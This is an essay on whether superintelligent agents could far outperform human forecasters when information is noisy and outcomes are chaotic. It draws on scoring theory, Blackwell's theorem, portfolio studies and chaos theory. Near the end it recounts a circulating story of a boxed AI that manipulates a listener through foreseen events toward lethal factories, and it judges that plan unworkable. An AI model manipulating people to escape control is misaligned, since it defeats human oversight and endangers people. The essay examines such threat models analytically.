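# Whether superintelligent agents could far outperform humans when information is noisy and much is unknowable

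## The dispute and the terms it uses

Suppose a presidential election is a year away and the polls show a close race between the incumbent and a challenger. A very good human forecaster studies the polls, the economy and past elections, and gives the incumbent a 55% chance. A mind far more capable than any person, given the same material, might say 56%, or it might say 95% and be right about 95% of the time when it is that confident about such elections. How much better than the best human could any mind forecast this election?

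Computer scientists, forecasters and writers on AI disagree about whether superintelligent agents could far outperform humans when information is noisy and much is unknowable. The same disagreement arises over markets, wars, company strategy and the behavior of individual people. Some expect superintelligent agents to predict and decide far better than people in nearly every field. Others think that no agent can predict much of the future, and that skilled people already do about as well on the hard questions as any agent could.

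### Superintelligence and the human it is up against

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, starts from that definition and ties it to prediction, treating an agent as intelligent to the extent that it can learn from few observations which of its actions will best serve its goals. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a more extreme mind, which has as much computing power and memory as one likes but must still obey the laws of physics. They chose it because any limit on such a mind also applies to every weaker one. However, what it could do is a poor guide to what the first machines that surpass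 humans could do.

Bostrom's definition is the more common one, and its phrase "virtually all" allows for exceptions. Election forecasting would be one if no agent could do it much better than a good human forecaster. The dispute is over how many such exceptions there are and how much they matter, which a definition cannot settle.

The human side of the comparison is also ambiguous. "The best human" may mean a lone expert, a practised team, or a team with good software. The choice matters because a machine could far outperform an unaided person but only slightly outperform one aided by software. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people who work with its help. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), likewise compared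 a machine that makes long-term plans with humans who have AI tools.

### Noise and two sorts of uncertainty

Some of what a forecaster looks at is noise, meaning variation in data or judgements that carries no information about the outcome. Two honest polls of the same electorate on the same day will differ by a point or two because each reached different people, and that difference doesn't help predict who will win.

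A forecaster's remaining uncertainty is partly reducible and partly irreducible. Reducible uncertainty, which statisticians also call epistemic uncertainty, would shrink with more data, a better model or more thought. Irreducible uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty or irreducible error, remains however well anyone uses the available information. For example, an election forecaster's uncertainty from misreading the polls is reducible, but if the result will depend on a scandal that begins with a chance meeting nine months from now, that part of the uncertainty is probably irreducible today.

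Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what information is available to the agent. A spinning coin is an even bet for a spectator and perhaps a better one for somebody with a high-speed camera. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a larger example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He writes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. An agent that can collect new evidence may therefore be able to reduce uncertainty that is irreducible for an agent that can only think.

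The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the extreme version of this view in 1814, when he imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature at one instant and so could predict the future with certainty. Heninger and Johnson answer that nobody can measure the present exactly, and that in a chaotic system small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so even tiny measurement errors eventually ruin a detailed forecast.

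### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probabilistic forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose ten incumbents stand for re-election and six win. Ann gives each of them a 60% chance. Each winner adds (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to her total and each loser adds 0.6² = 0.36, so her score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Ben gives 80% to five incumbents, four of whom win, and 40% to the other five, two of whom win. His score is (4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.20.

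Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, meaning that events to which each gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ben still does better, because he could tell some of the strong incumbents from the weak ones. Calibration alone takes little skill, since anyone who knows how often incumbents win can achieve it.

The ceiling on a task is the best performance any agent could reach with the given information, and headroom is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. Lower Brier scores are better, so the ceiling here is the lowest attainable score. Suppose Ben is the best living human forecaster and his 0.20 reflects his skill over many elections, not luck in ten. If the lowest attainable score is 0.19, the headroom is 0.01, and a superintelligence could do only slightly better than Ben. If it is 0.05, Ben is much nearer to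 the person who always says 50% than to the ceiling. Ben's score is the same in both cases, so nobody can work out the headroom from it.

### Two ways for headroom to be small

Heninger and Johnson point out two different reasons why it may be hard to do a task much better than humans do. The task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly. Their example is tic-tac-toe, in which two careful players always draw and a cleverer player could do no better. Or the task may be so hard that no agent, however intelligent, can do it well. Their standard example is weather. They write that after about ten days, the big simulations do worse than a guess from the historical climate of the place. A forecast's prediction horizon is how far ahead it can be made before it stops beating a simple baseline like this one.

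Barak and Edelman quote similar advice to forecasters from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments. He tells them to skip "clocklike" questions, where rules of thumb come close to the right answer, and "cloud-like" ones, where even fancy statistical models do no better than random guessing. Effort is more useful on questions between these extremes. Chess also lies between them, and software has far surpassed people at it. Barak and Edelman note that the best human players have no meaningful chance against a program running on an ordinary laptop.

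A person and a machine can tie because both perform almost perfectly, as at tic-tac-toe, or because the outcome is unpredictable, as with a fair coin toss, where both get a Brier score of 0.25 by forecasting 50%. A mediocre human score on a question between these extremes is harder to interpret, because people may be close to the best possible score or far below it. Evidence that experts forecast wars badly therefore does not show whether a better mind would forecast them well.

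Most real subjects, such as geopolitics, include questions whose answers are nearly certain, questions that are close to coin-tosses, and questions everywhere in between. Any figure for the headroom "in forecasting" therefore depends heavily on which questions it covers.

### Three questions that writers run together

Hardly anyone denies that forecasting ability has a ceiling. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander thinks two things should be uncontroversial. The first is that no forecaster can be right about everything, because some possible questions concern quantum events that are unpredictable even in principle. The second is that the ceiling must be at least slightly above the best human forecasters, if only because they sometimes have a bad day.

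The main disagreement is about how close humans are to the limits on prediction, and showing that such limits exist does not settle it. Sotala makes this point in reply to Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016). On Sotala's summary, they held that extra intelligence brings little benefit beyond some level, because an unpredictable environment forces an agent to use exponentially more resources to evaluate possibilities. Sotala accepts that the limits are real, but replies that they do not imply that humans are particularly close to them, or that a machine would take long to go from below the human level to above it. The reply seems logically right. The speed of light limits travel, for example, but that limit gave people in 1800 no reason to think that transport would never get much faster than horses.

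The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects to the inference from "chaos sets bounds on prediction" to "a superintelligence cannot be much cleverer than we are". It argues that the same reasoning, applied to humans, would show that people cannot carry out plans in a chaotic world, which they plainly do. These points leave open how far people are from the best possible performance, which has to be measured field by field.

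The wiki of AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, also raises the question of how much intelligence it takes to reach a given level of skill. Even where the headroom is large, improving on human performance may be so hard that an agent slightly more intelligent than people gains almost nothing, and only a vastly more intelligent one gains much.

**Does a small advantage matter in practice?** An agent's edge is its advantage over the market price or an opponent on a single bet, move or decision. Suppose a machine scores 0.19 where Ben scores 0.20. The difference is almost worthless to somebody who cares about one election, but it may be worth a fortune to somebody who places thousands of bets. Even a large advantage in foresight may be worth little to an agent that cannot act on it.

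A view about how close people are to the best possible performance doesn't determine a view about how dangerous superintelligent agents would be. Someone may think that people are close to that limit and still fear a machine slightly better at everything, or think that people are far below it and expect no great harm.

### Who holds what

Of these writers, Narayanan and Kapoor place human performance closest to the ceiling. They expect AI to far outperform humans at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They treat irreducible error as the limit on performance, and say that humans are "essentially near that limit" in forecasting geopolitical events. Barak and Edelman (2022) argue more narrowly that the benefits of superior information-processing shrink as plans reach further ahead, so a machine would have a bigger advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive. Heninger and Johnson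 (2023) mainly argue that ceilings exist. They think chaos in the brain likely makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but they accept that many other tasks leave ample room for improvement.

Amodei takes a position between the camps. He applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. He argues that extra intelligence helps only where intelligence is in short supply, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five other factors that can run short.

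- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- Data may be lacking, as with the particle physicists.
- Some things are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system such as three bodies that move under one another's gravity, he expects even an incredibly powerful AI to predict only marginally further ahead than today's people and computers.
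- Humans impose constraints, through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws cap the speed of travel and the density of computation.

Only the lack of data and intrinsic complexity directly affect what an agent can know, while the other limits slow down what it can do with its knowledge. Amodei rejects as equally implausible the views that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He also expects intelligence to find ways around many of the limits over time, though never around physical law. In a thread on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that he had gone far enough and asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks cannot be sped up or bypassed.

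Sotala grants that prediction has limits but concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further. Their page *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win. They think the same holds for an AI that steers events in the real world, and that the smarter it is, the more reliably it will reach its goals. Chess has no chance or hidden information, and much of their disagreement with Barak and Edelman is about whether the comparison still holds in a world that has plenty of both.

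Only Alexander gives odds. He thinks AI forecasters will either level off at or slightly above the best humans, because the best humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can know, or keep improving until they far outperform them. He favors the second outcome by about 70 to 30 and expects to find out which is right within a year or two.

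## What statistical theory says about the best possible forecast

Statistical theory exactly defines the ceiling on forecasting performance, at least for questions whose possible answers are known in advance, as the expected score of an ideal forecaster who makes perfect use of a given body of information. This definition separates the improvements an agent could make by thinking better from those that need new evidence.

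### The ideal forecaster

Suppose a forecaster has seen the polls and economic figures for an election, and incumbents win 80% of elections with similar polls and figures. The conditional probability that the incumbent wins, given what she knows, is 0.8. She could forecast 80%, or she could make a more confident forecast and hope for a better score.

Let p be the conditional probability and q her forecast. With probability p the incumbent wins and she scores (1 − q)². Otherwise she scores q². Her expected Brier score is therefore

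p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Her best forecast is therefore 80%, with an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If she says 100% or 60% instead, her expected score worsens to 0.20. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when forecasting p always gives a better expected score than any other forecast.

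The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible uncertainty. It is largest for a coin toss, at 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Over many questions, the ideal forecaster's expected score is the mean of p(1 − p). Bröcker (2008) proved a general version of this result in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. Under any strictly proper score, the conditional probability does better on average than any other forecast from the same information, whether the forecaster is a person or a superintelligence.

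In practice p is often hard to estimate. Weather forecasters can do it because, as Bröcker notes, they issue forecasts for years under fairly stable conditions and can check them against a large archive. The ceiling for forecasts of war may be just as real, but nobody has a comparable archive of wars from which to estimate it.

### Which parts of a score intelligence can improve

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split a Brier score into three parts, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out his result:

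Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

- Uncertainty is the score of somebody who always forecasts the base rate, meaning the share of all the events that happen. If the base rate is b, it equals b(1 − b).
- Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort likely events from unlikely ones. To compute it, group the events by the probability the forecaster gave them, and average the squared distance between each group's actual frequency and the base rate.
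- Calibration error is the average squared distance between the probability the forecaster gave and the actual frequency in that group. Statisticians usually call it "reliability", a confusing name for something that should be low.

Ann and Ben, the two election forecasters from the previous section, faced a base rate of 60%, so uncertainty was 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both had a calibration error of zero. Ann gave every incumbent the same chance, so her resolution was also zero and she scored 0.24. Ben's two groups of incumbents won 80% and 40% of the time, each 20 points from the base rate, so his resolution was 0.2² = 0.04. His score was therefore 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20.

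No forecaster can change the uncertainty term, except by influencing the events. Calibration error is easy to reduce, since someone who learns that her "90%" events happen 80% of the time can start saying 80%. A more intelligent forecaster has the most to gain in resolution, because she may notice differences between cases that others miss. But the available information limits resolution, which can never exceed the variance of the ideal forecaster's probabilities.

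Bröcker points out that a forecaster with better information can still score worse if he is poorly calibrated. For example, a pundit might be able to tell events with a 60% chance from events with a 40% chance, but call them 90% and 10%. He would score 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 of someone who knows nothing and always says 50%.

### Better thinking and new information compared

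Suppose the available information supports a probability of 0.8 for half the events in a large set of questions and 0.2 for the other half. The ideal forecaster scores 0.16, because p(1 − p) is 0.16 in both cases.

A good human forecaster might make estimates that are right on average but noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the right answer is 80%, for example, she might say 70% half the time and 90% the other half. If her errors are unrelated to the outcomes, they raise her score by 0.1² = 0.01, from 0.16 to 0.17. A superintelligence with the same information could remove that noise and score 0.16, but no better.

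Suppose new information then reveals whether one of the parties is about to split. Of the events at 0.8, four in five turn out to have a probability of 0.95 and one in five a probability of 0.2. Of the events at 0.2, four in five turn out to have a probability of 0.05 and one in five a probability of 0.8. The average within each half is unchanged (for the events at 0.8, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8), but the ideal score falls to 0.8 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.07.

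| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.25 |
| Noisy, with the old information | 0.17 |
| Ideal, with the old information | 0.16 |
| Noisy, with the new information | 0.08 |
| Ideal, with the new information | 0.07 |

In this example, perfect reasoning improves the score by 0.01 and the new information improves it by 0.09. A noisy human who has the new information easily beats an ideal forecaster who lacks it. However, this comparison depends on invented numbers. If the human's noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, removing it would improve the score by 0.09, as much as the new information does. How noisy real forecasters are has to be measured.

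The ceiling therefore depends on the information available, and a claim that humans are near it is incomplete until it specifies which information. If the news about the split came from a spy, nobody could have reached 0.07 without one. But if the news was spread across ten thousand local newspaper reports that no human had time to read and combine, the ceiling was 0.07 all along, and a forecaster who said 80% and 20% was far from it even though her calibration was perfect. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence and forecasting seems to me to be about how often the second case occurs.

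### When one source of information is better than another

The ideal forecaster in the example can only gain, on average, from the new information. Choosing between two sources is often harder. A general choosing between a spy and a satellite would normally want to know what decision the information is for. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) extended his 1951 theorem identifying the cases where the same source is better whatever the decision.

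The theorem relies on the idea of garbling. One report is a garbling of another if somebody could produce it from the other by adding noise or discarding detail, without observing the world again. For example, a headline that gives only the leader in a poll is a garbling of the full poll. Blackwell proved that the full poll is at least as good as the headline for every decision-maker, whatever their aims and prior beliefs. He also proved the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, the second is a garbling of the first.

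One half of this result is easy to prove, but the converse is much harder. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains the easy half. Anyone with the full poll can write the headline herself and then do whatever a reader of the headline would have done, so the full poll cannot leave her worse off.

In many pairs of sources, neither is better for every decision. Suppose one scout reports every real attack but also raises a false alarm on one quiet night in ten, while a second never raises a false alarm but misses one attack in ten. Neither scout's reports are a garbling of the other's. A commander who most fears a surprise attack will prefer the first scout, while one who most fears a needless mobilization will prefer the second. Rauh and colleagues analyze a pair with the same structure.

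A signal can carry more Shannon information than another and still be less useful for a decision, so counting bits doesn't show which signal is better. Rauh and colleagues construct two signals about a quantity with three possible values, where one signal carries at least as much Shannon information as the other however likely each value is. For a certain decision, the less informative signal is worth 1/2 and the more informative one only 3/8. The extra information mostly helps to identify a value for which the choice doesn't affect the payoff.

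Blackwell's theorem supports one part of the skeptics' case. An agent's conclusions from a poll are a garbling of the poll and whatever else the agent knew, so no amount of thought can make them more useful to an ideal decision-maker than that raw material. But the theorem assumes that calculation is perfect and takes no time or effort. An official with an hour to spare would find a good two-page summary more useful than a warehouse of documents, even though the summary is a garbling of them. A superintelligence could gain a large advantage over people simply by coming much closer to making ideal use of all the documents.

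### Why sophistication helps little when data are few

An agent also has to estimate probabilities from data, and when the data are limited and noisy, a complex method can do worse than a simple one. The best-known demonstration comes from investment.

In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor who cares only about the average and the variance of returns should divide money among risky assets. His formula requires each asset's expected return and variance, and the covariance of every pair. For 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 350 numbers from past returns. The crude alternative is to put an equal share into each asset, which requires no estimates.

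*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal weighting with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets. The models included Markowitz's own and several that statisticians had designed to cope with estimation error. Each model's portfolio was built from past returns and tested on later ones (an out-of-sample test). None of the 14 was consistently better than equal weighting on the Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate per unit of volatility), the certainty-equivalent return (the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead) or the amount of trading required.

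Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that Markowitz's method and its extensions need around 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors usually estimate such models from five or ten years of data.

*1/N*, an earlier draft by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), gives an example of how a small error can distort a portfolio. Two assets both have a true expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor mistakenly puts one asset's expected return at 9%, Markowitz's formula recommends putting 635% of the money into that asset and betting 535% against the other, because the small error looks like a great opportunity.

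Errors of this size are hard to avoid. When yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%, the average of ten years of returns has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take 400 years of returns from a market that never changed.

More recent data give similar but more mixed results. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023. On a set of US industry portfolios, Markowitz's method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.55 when fitted with hindsight, but only 0.06 when fitted using only the previous ten years. Equal weighting got 0.22. On another set, built from shares sorted by company size and book value, Markowitz's method beat equal weighting by 0.42 to 0.19. No strategy did best on every dataset, though more of them beat equal weighting on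 some data than in the original study.

A superintelligence restricted to 120 months of past returns would face the same shortage of data. It would probably recognize how poor its estimates were and hold close to equal weights, so it would do about as well as a person who knew no portfolio theory and split their money evenly. But real investors can also read company accounts, visit factories and study how similar firms fared. The 2006 draft recommends looking for regularities in particular kinds of assets to improve the estimates. The portfolio studies are good evidence that elaborate processing cannot make up for a short, noisy record, but much weaker evidence about an agent that can find other things to learn from.

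### Can an agent improve its predictions by thinking alone?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses prediction's dependence on data to argue against Bostrom's fear of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Benthall argues that getting smarter in any field partly means predicting better in it, so if prediction is highly resistant to self-improvement, there will be no explosion.

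He models the agent as a Bayesian reasoner. It starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to sum to one. This leaves four things the agent could improve.

- Its calculations could become more accurate, but never better than perfect.
- They could become faster, up to the limit of the hardware.
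- Its prior could be closer to the truth. Benthall calls the prior unalterable, because it consists by definition of whatever the agent did not learn from data, so the agent has no intelligent way to revise it.
- It could get better data. Benthall sees no fixed limit here, but the agent has to interact with the world to collect data, and it may find each further piece harder to get.

He concludes that a self-improving agent would mainly need hardware and data, and that regulators should focus on these. He concedes that this is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

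The argument is sound for an agent that already reasons almost perfectly. It settles much less about other agents because a limit on accuracy doesn't show that anyone is near it, as Sotala said of limits on prediction in general. Benthall's own alternative to an explosion is steady growth, which he shows would eventually result if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. That growth could still carry a machine far past people, only more slowly.

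Benthall's treatment of the prior seems to me the weakest step in his argument. A perfect Bayesian has already assigned a probability to every hypothesis, so it gains nothing from further thought. Real reasoners have considered only a few hypotheses and can think of new ones. For example, astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, without any new observations of Mercury. An agent can also bring a better prior to a new problem because it has studied thousands of related ones. Benthall could fairly call that data, but the agent may already have it.

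Intelligence also affects how much an agent learns from each new observation. The statistician Lindley proposed a way to measure how much information an experiment adds to what the experimenter already knows, and applied it to the design of experiments whose purpose is knowledge. Suppose a detective has eight equally likely suspects and may ask only yes-or-no questions. She can always find the culprit in three questions if she splits the remaining suspects in half each time, but she may need seven if she asks about one suspect at a time. A better detective therefore needs fewer answers, though Benthall is right that she can't solve the case without asking anything. This advantage will be smaller in fields where each answer reveals little, and in a chaotic system even many well-chosen measurements may extend a forecast only slightly.

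A third possibility is that people leave much of the existing data unused. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causal factors and six steps, and he expects a machine with more working memory to handle far more. He also reports that superforecasters without access to secret material were more accurate than intelligence analysts who had it. If so, making better use of public information mattered more than having extra information. But this claim comes from a newspaper columnist's account of what one participant told him, and Sotala warns that the intelligence agencies have never confirmed it. There are far better records for studying a similar question, whether share prices already reflect all public information.

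Benthall therefore has a good case that an agent cannot keep improving its predictions forever without new evidence. He doesn't show how much it could improve before it needed new evidence, or how quickly a capable agent could get it.

### Events nobody thought to ask about

All of these results assume a list of possible outcomes. Bröcker assumes a finite set of alternatives, such as rain, hail, snow and sunshine, exactly one of which happens. Blackwell's decision-makers likewise know the possible states of the world and are unsure only which one is actual.

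Suppose that in 1985 a panel writes a hundred questions about the next ten years of Soviet politics. The questions cover the party leadership, the harvests and the size of the army, but not whether the Soviet Union will survive. A forecaster could answer them all as well as the available information allows and still be unprepared for the Soviet collapse, the most important event of the decade. This would not worsen her Brier score, because she never gave the collapse a probability.

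The panel could add "something not on this list" as an answer, and a careful forecaster might learn to give it about the right probability. That would make the scoring more complete but hardly help anyone prepare. A government that correctly assigns a 10% chance to some unlisted upheaval still doesn't know whether to store grain, move troops or open negotiations.

Listing possible outcomes is a different skill from assigning probabilities to them, and a superintelligence might be much better at it than people. It might also miss many of the same outcomes people do, because the clues are missing or there are too many possibilities to search. Neither the Brier score nor Blackwell's theorem can be used to estimate the limit of this skill or how close people already are to it.

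## What chaos theory says about how far ahead anyone can predict

An agent can know the exact laws of a chaotic system and every possible outcome, and still be unable to forecast it for long, because small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A simple formula gives how long a detailed forecast can last, and it applies to both people and superintelligences.

### Why better measurements buy so little time

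Suppose a dispatcher predicts a train's position from its speed, and her figure for the speed is 1 km/h too high. Her forecast will be wrong by 1 km after an hour and by 10 km after ten hours. If she measures the speed ten times more accurately, her forecast will take ten times as long, a hundred hours, to be wrong by 10 km.

In a chaotic system the error multiplies instead of adding up. If the error in measuring the starting state is δ₀, then after a time t it has grown to about

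δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt).

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two almost identical starting states move apart. If λ is 0.7 per day, for example, the error doubles about once a day. Suppose the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δ₀ e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

ChaosBook, a graduate textbook, has the same formula with the size of the whole system as the tolerated error.

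Measuring ten times more accurately adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon, however accurate the measurements already were. The dispatcher multiplied her horizon by ten, but with λ at 0.7 per day, a forecaster of this system gains a little over three days, and needs another tenfold improvement to gain the next three.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, but the paths stay within a limited region, so they have to fold back and mix. The limited region also keeps the error from growing forever, so the exponential formula holds only while the error is still small. Exponential growth alone does not make a system chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of a number that grows by 10% at every step. Two starting values move apart exponentially, but they keep growing and nothing complicated happens.

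The horizon also depends on λ, which varies enormously between systems. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that the slow flow of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but forecast errors would probably take at least 100,000 years to grow much. Chaos would then put no practical limit on human forecasts of that flow. For weather, the best-measured case, chaos limits forecasts to days.

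### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates the prediction horizon for a simplified pinball table where a ball bounces between three round disks. There is no friction, slope or spin. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between the disks, L, are 5 cm.

Two balls travel toward the same disk, of radius R, on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is round, they hit it at angles that differ by at least d/R, and the bounce doubles that difference. After crossing the gap L to the next disk, the balls are at least 2L/R × d apart. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and the exponential growth rate λ is about ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce.

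| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 1 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.4 |
| 1 micrometre | 5.7 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.0 |
| 1 picometre | 14.3 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above, which extends the forecast by about four bounces. An error of 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, grows to 1 cm after about 11 bounces. After 12 bounces it is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the disk.

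Heninger concludes that nobody could ever predict more than 12 bounces, arguing that quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This seems too strong for something as heavy as a pinball. By a rough calculation, the quantum limit for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second is around 20 bounces, though the vibrating atoms in the ball and disks would probably spoil the forecast sooner. But the mistake hardly matters, because placing the ball ten million times more precisely than the width of an atom gains only about ten bounces.

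These figures show that even a low limit on prediction can be far above human performance. Somebody who judges the ball's position by eye to within a millimetre can predict one bounce, or perhaps two. A machine that measured it to the width of an atom could predict 11. But the machine's advantage would come from its instruments. The geometry is easy, so a superintelligence with only the human's millimetre estimate would do no better than a person with a calculator.

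### From atoms to human behavior

Heninger and Johnson apply the same reasoning to people. Nobody can remove all microscopic uncertainty, chaos amplifies whatever is left, and parts of the brain can behave chaotically. They conclude that no intelligence, however great, could predict certain things about what a person will do.

The part of the argument about microscopic uncertainty is secure, because every instrument has finite precision, every calculation has some rounding error, and heat and quantum effects add further uncertainty. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) adds a weaker argument from the second law of thermodynamics. An agent that knew how every atom in a gas was moving could sort the fast atoms from the slow ones and extract useful energy without using any, which the second law forbids. The usual answer is that storing and erasing the measurements uses at least as much energy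 as the sorting yields. On that view, an agent could have such knowledge without violating the second law, but would have to use energy to handle the measurements.

Heninger's calculation proves that small errors grow on the idealized table, and AI Impacts says that proofs are also possible for many fluids. Proofs are much harder for systems with many interacting parts, such as markets and food webs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematical definitions of chaos apply to models, so a conclusion about the world is only as good as the match between the model and the real system. ChaosBook adds that the Lyapunov exponent is an average over unlimited time, so nobody can strictly measure it in nature.

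The best evidence for chaos in the brain comes from single cells. Nautilus' *Your brain is on the brink of chaos* describes experiments on the squid giant axon, an unusually thick nerve fibre. The fibre rests at some surrounding sodium concentrations, fires regularly at others, and fires in unpredictable bursts at concentrations in between. In small networks of guinea pig neurons, according to AI Impacts, uncertainty about the network's state doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

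In one experiment on the retinas of salamander larvae and humans, responses to a flashing light became chaotic as the flashes sped up. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above 9, only every other response was the same, and above 12, only every fourth. Above 15, the responses became chaotic, and the human subjects said the light was flickering. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell was normally chaotic but became regular when the rabbit encountered a smell it had already learned.

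The evidence for chaos in whole brains is mixed. During an epileptic seizure, electrical recordings from the scalp are clearly chaotic, and the uncertainty in predicting them doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or only noise.

The random motion of atoms can change what a person does only if it is amplified at every scale from molecules to cells to the whole brain, so finding chaos in some neurons isn't enough to show that it does. Computers are designed to prevent this amplification. Their atoms also move unpredictably, but that motion doesn't flip bits between 0 and 1, so the same program gives the same result every time. AI Impacts thinks the amplification probably does continue through every scale for at least some important part of the brain in some circumstances, but concedes that this is hard to show.

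If the chain is unbroken, the chaotic parts of the brain's activity can be predicted only a very short time ahead. AI Impacts says that even the most accurate physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching that activity in the original within a second. The horizon formula gives a little longer. If the uncertainty doubles every half second, an initial error a million times smaller than the tolerated one takes 20 doublings, or ten seconds, to become too large.

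But predicting behavior doesn't always require predicting exactly how neurons will fire. In the retina experiment, anyone who knew the earlier results could have forecast that the next subject shown 16 flashes a second would say the light was flickering, even though nobody could have forecast the exact pattern of firing.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The objection that chaos would stop people from planning too works against the argument that chaos would keep superintelligent agents from planning much better than people. Heninger and Johnson make a weaker claim, and they anticipated the objection. They say people can often predict one another because the relevant parts of the brain aren't behaving chaotically at the time, or because the chaos has stable averages. People can also use their own brains, which work similarly, as a rough model of someone else's.

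Chaos leaves a superintelligence little room to improve on human predictions only if humans have already found nearly all the regularities that can be found. Nobody has shown this, and it is hard to believe while scientists are still finding new ones. AI Impacts itself notes that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, so it doubts Barak and Edelman's view that humans with AI tools could compete.

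Chaos rules out plans that rely on a long chain of unpredictable events. AI Impacts describes such a plan in a story that circulates among people who worry about AI. A machine locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which sets off a series of events that the machine has foreseen, ending with factories that can kill everyone. The plan would almost certainly fail, because each step depends on details that no intelligence could predict. AI Impacts admits that it never found the story in writing, and few people's fears depend on it.

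### Averages are often easier to predict than details

Nobody can predict which disk a pinball will hit on its 30th bounce. But a physicist can calculate what share of thousands of balls, fired at the disks from random positions, will still be bouncing after ten bounces. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas in much the same way, without following any single molecule. ChaosBook describes this as a shift from predicting individual paths to calculating averages over all possible paths.

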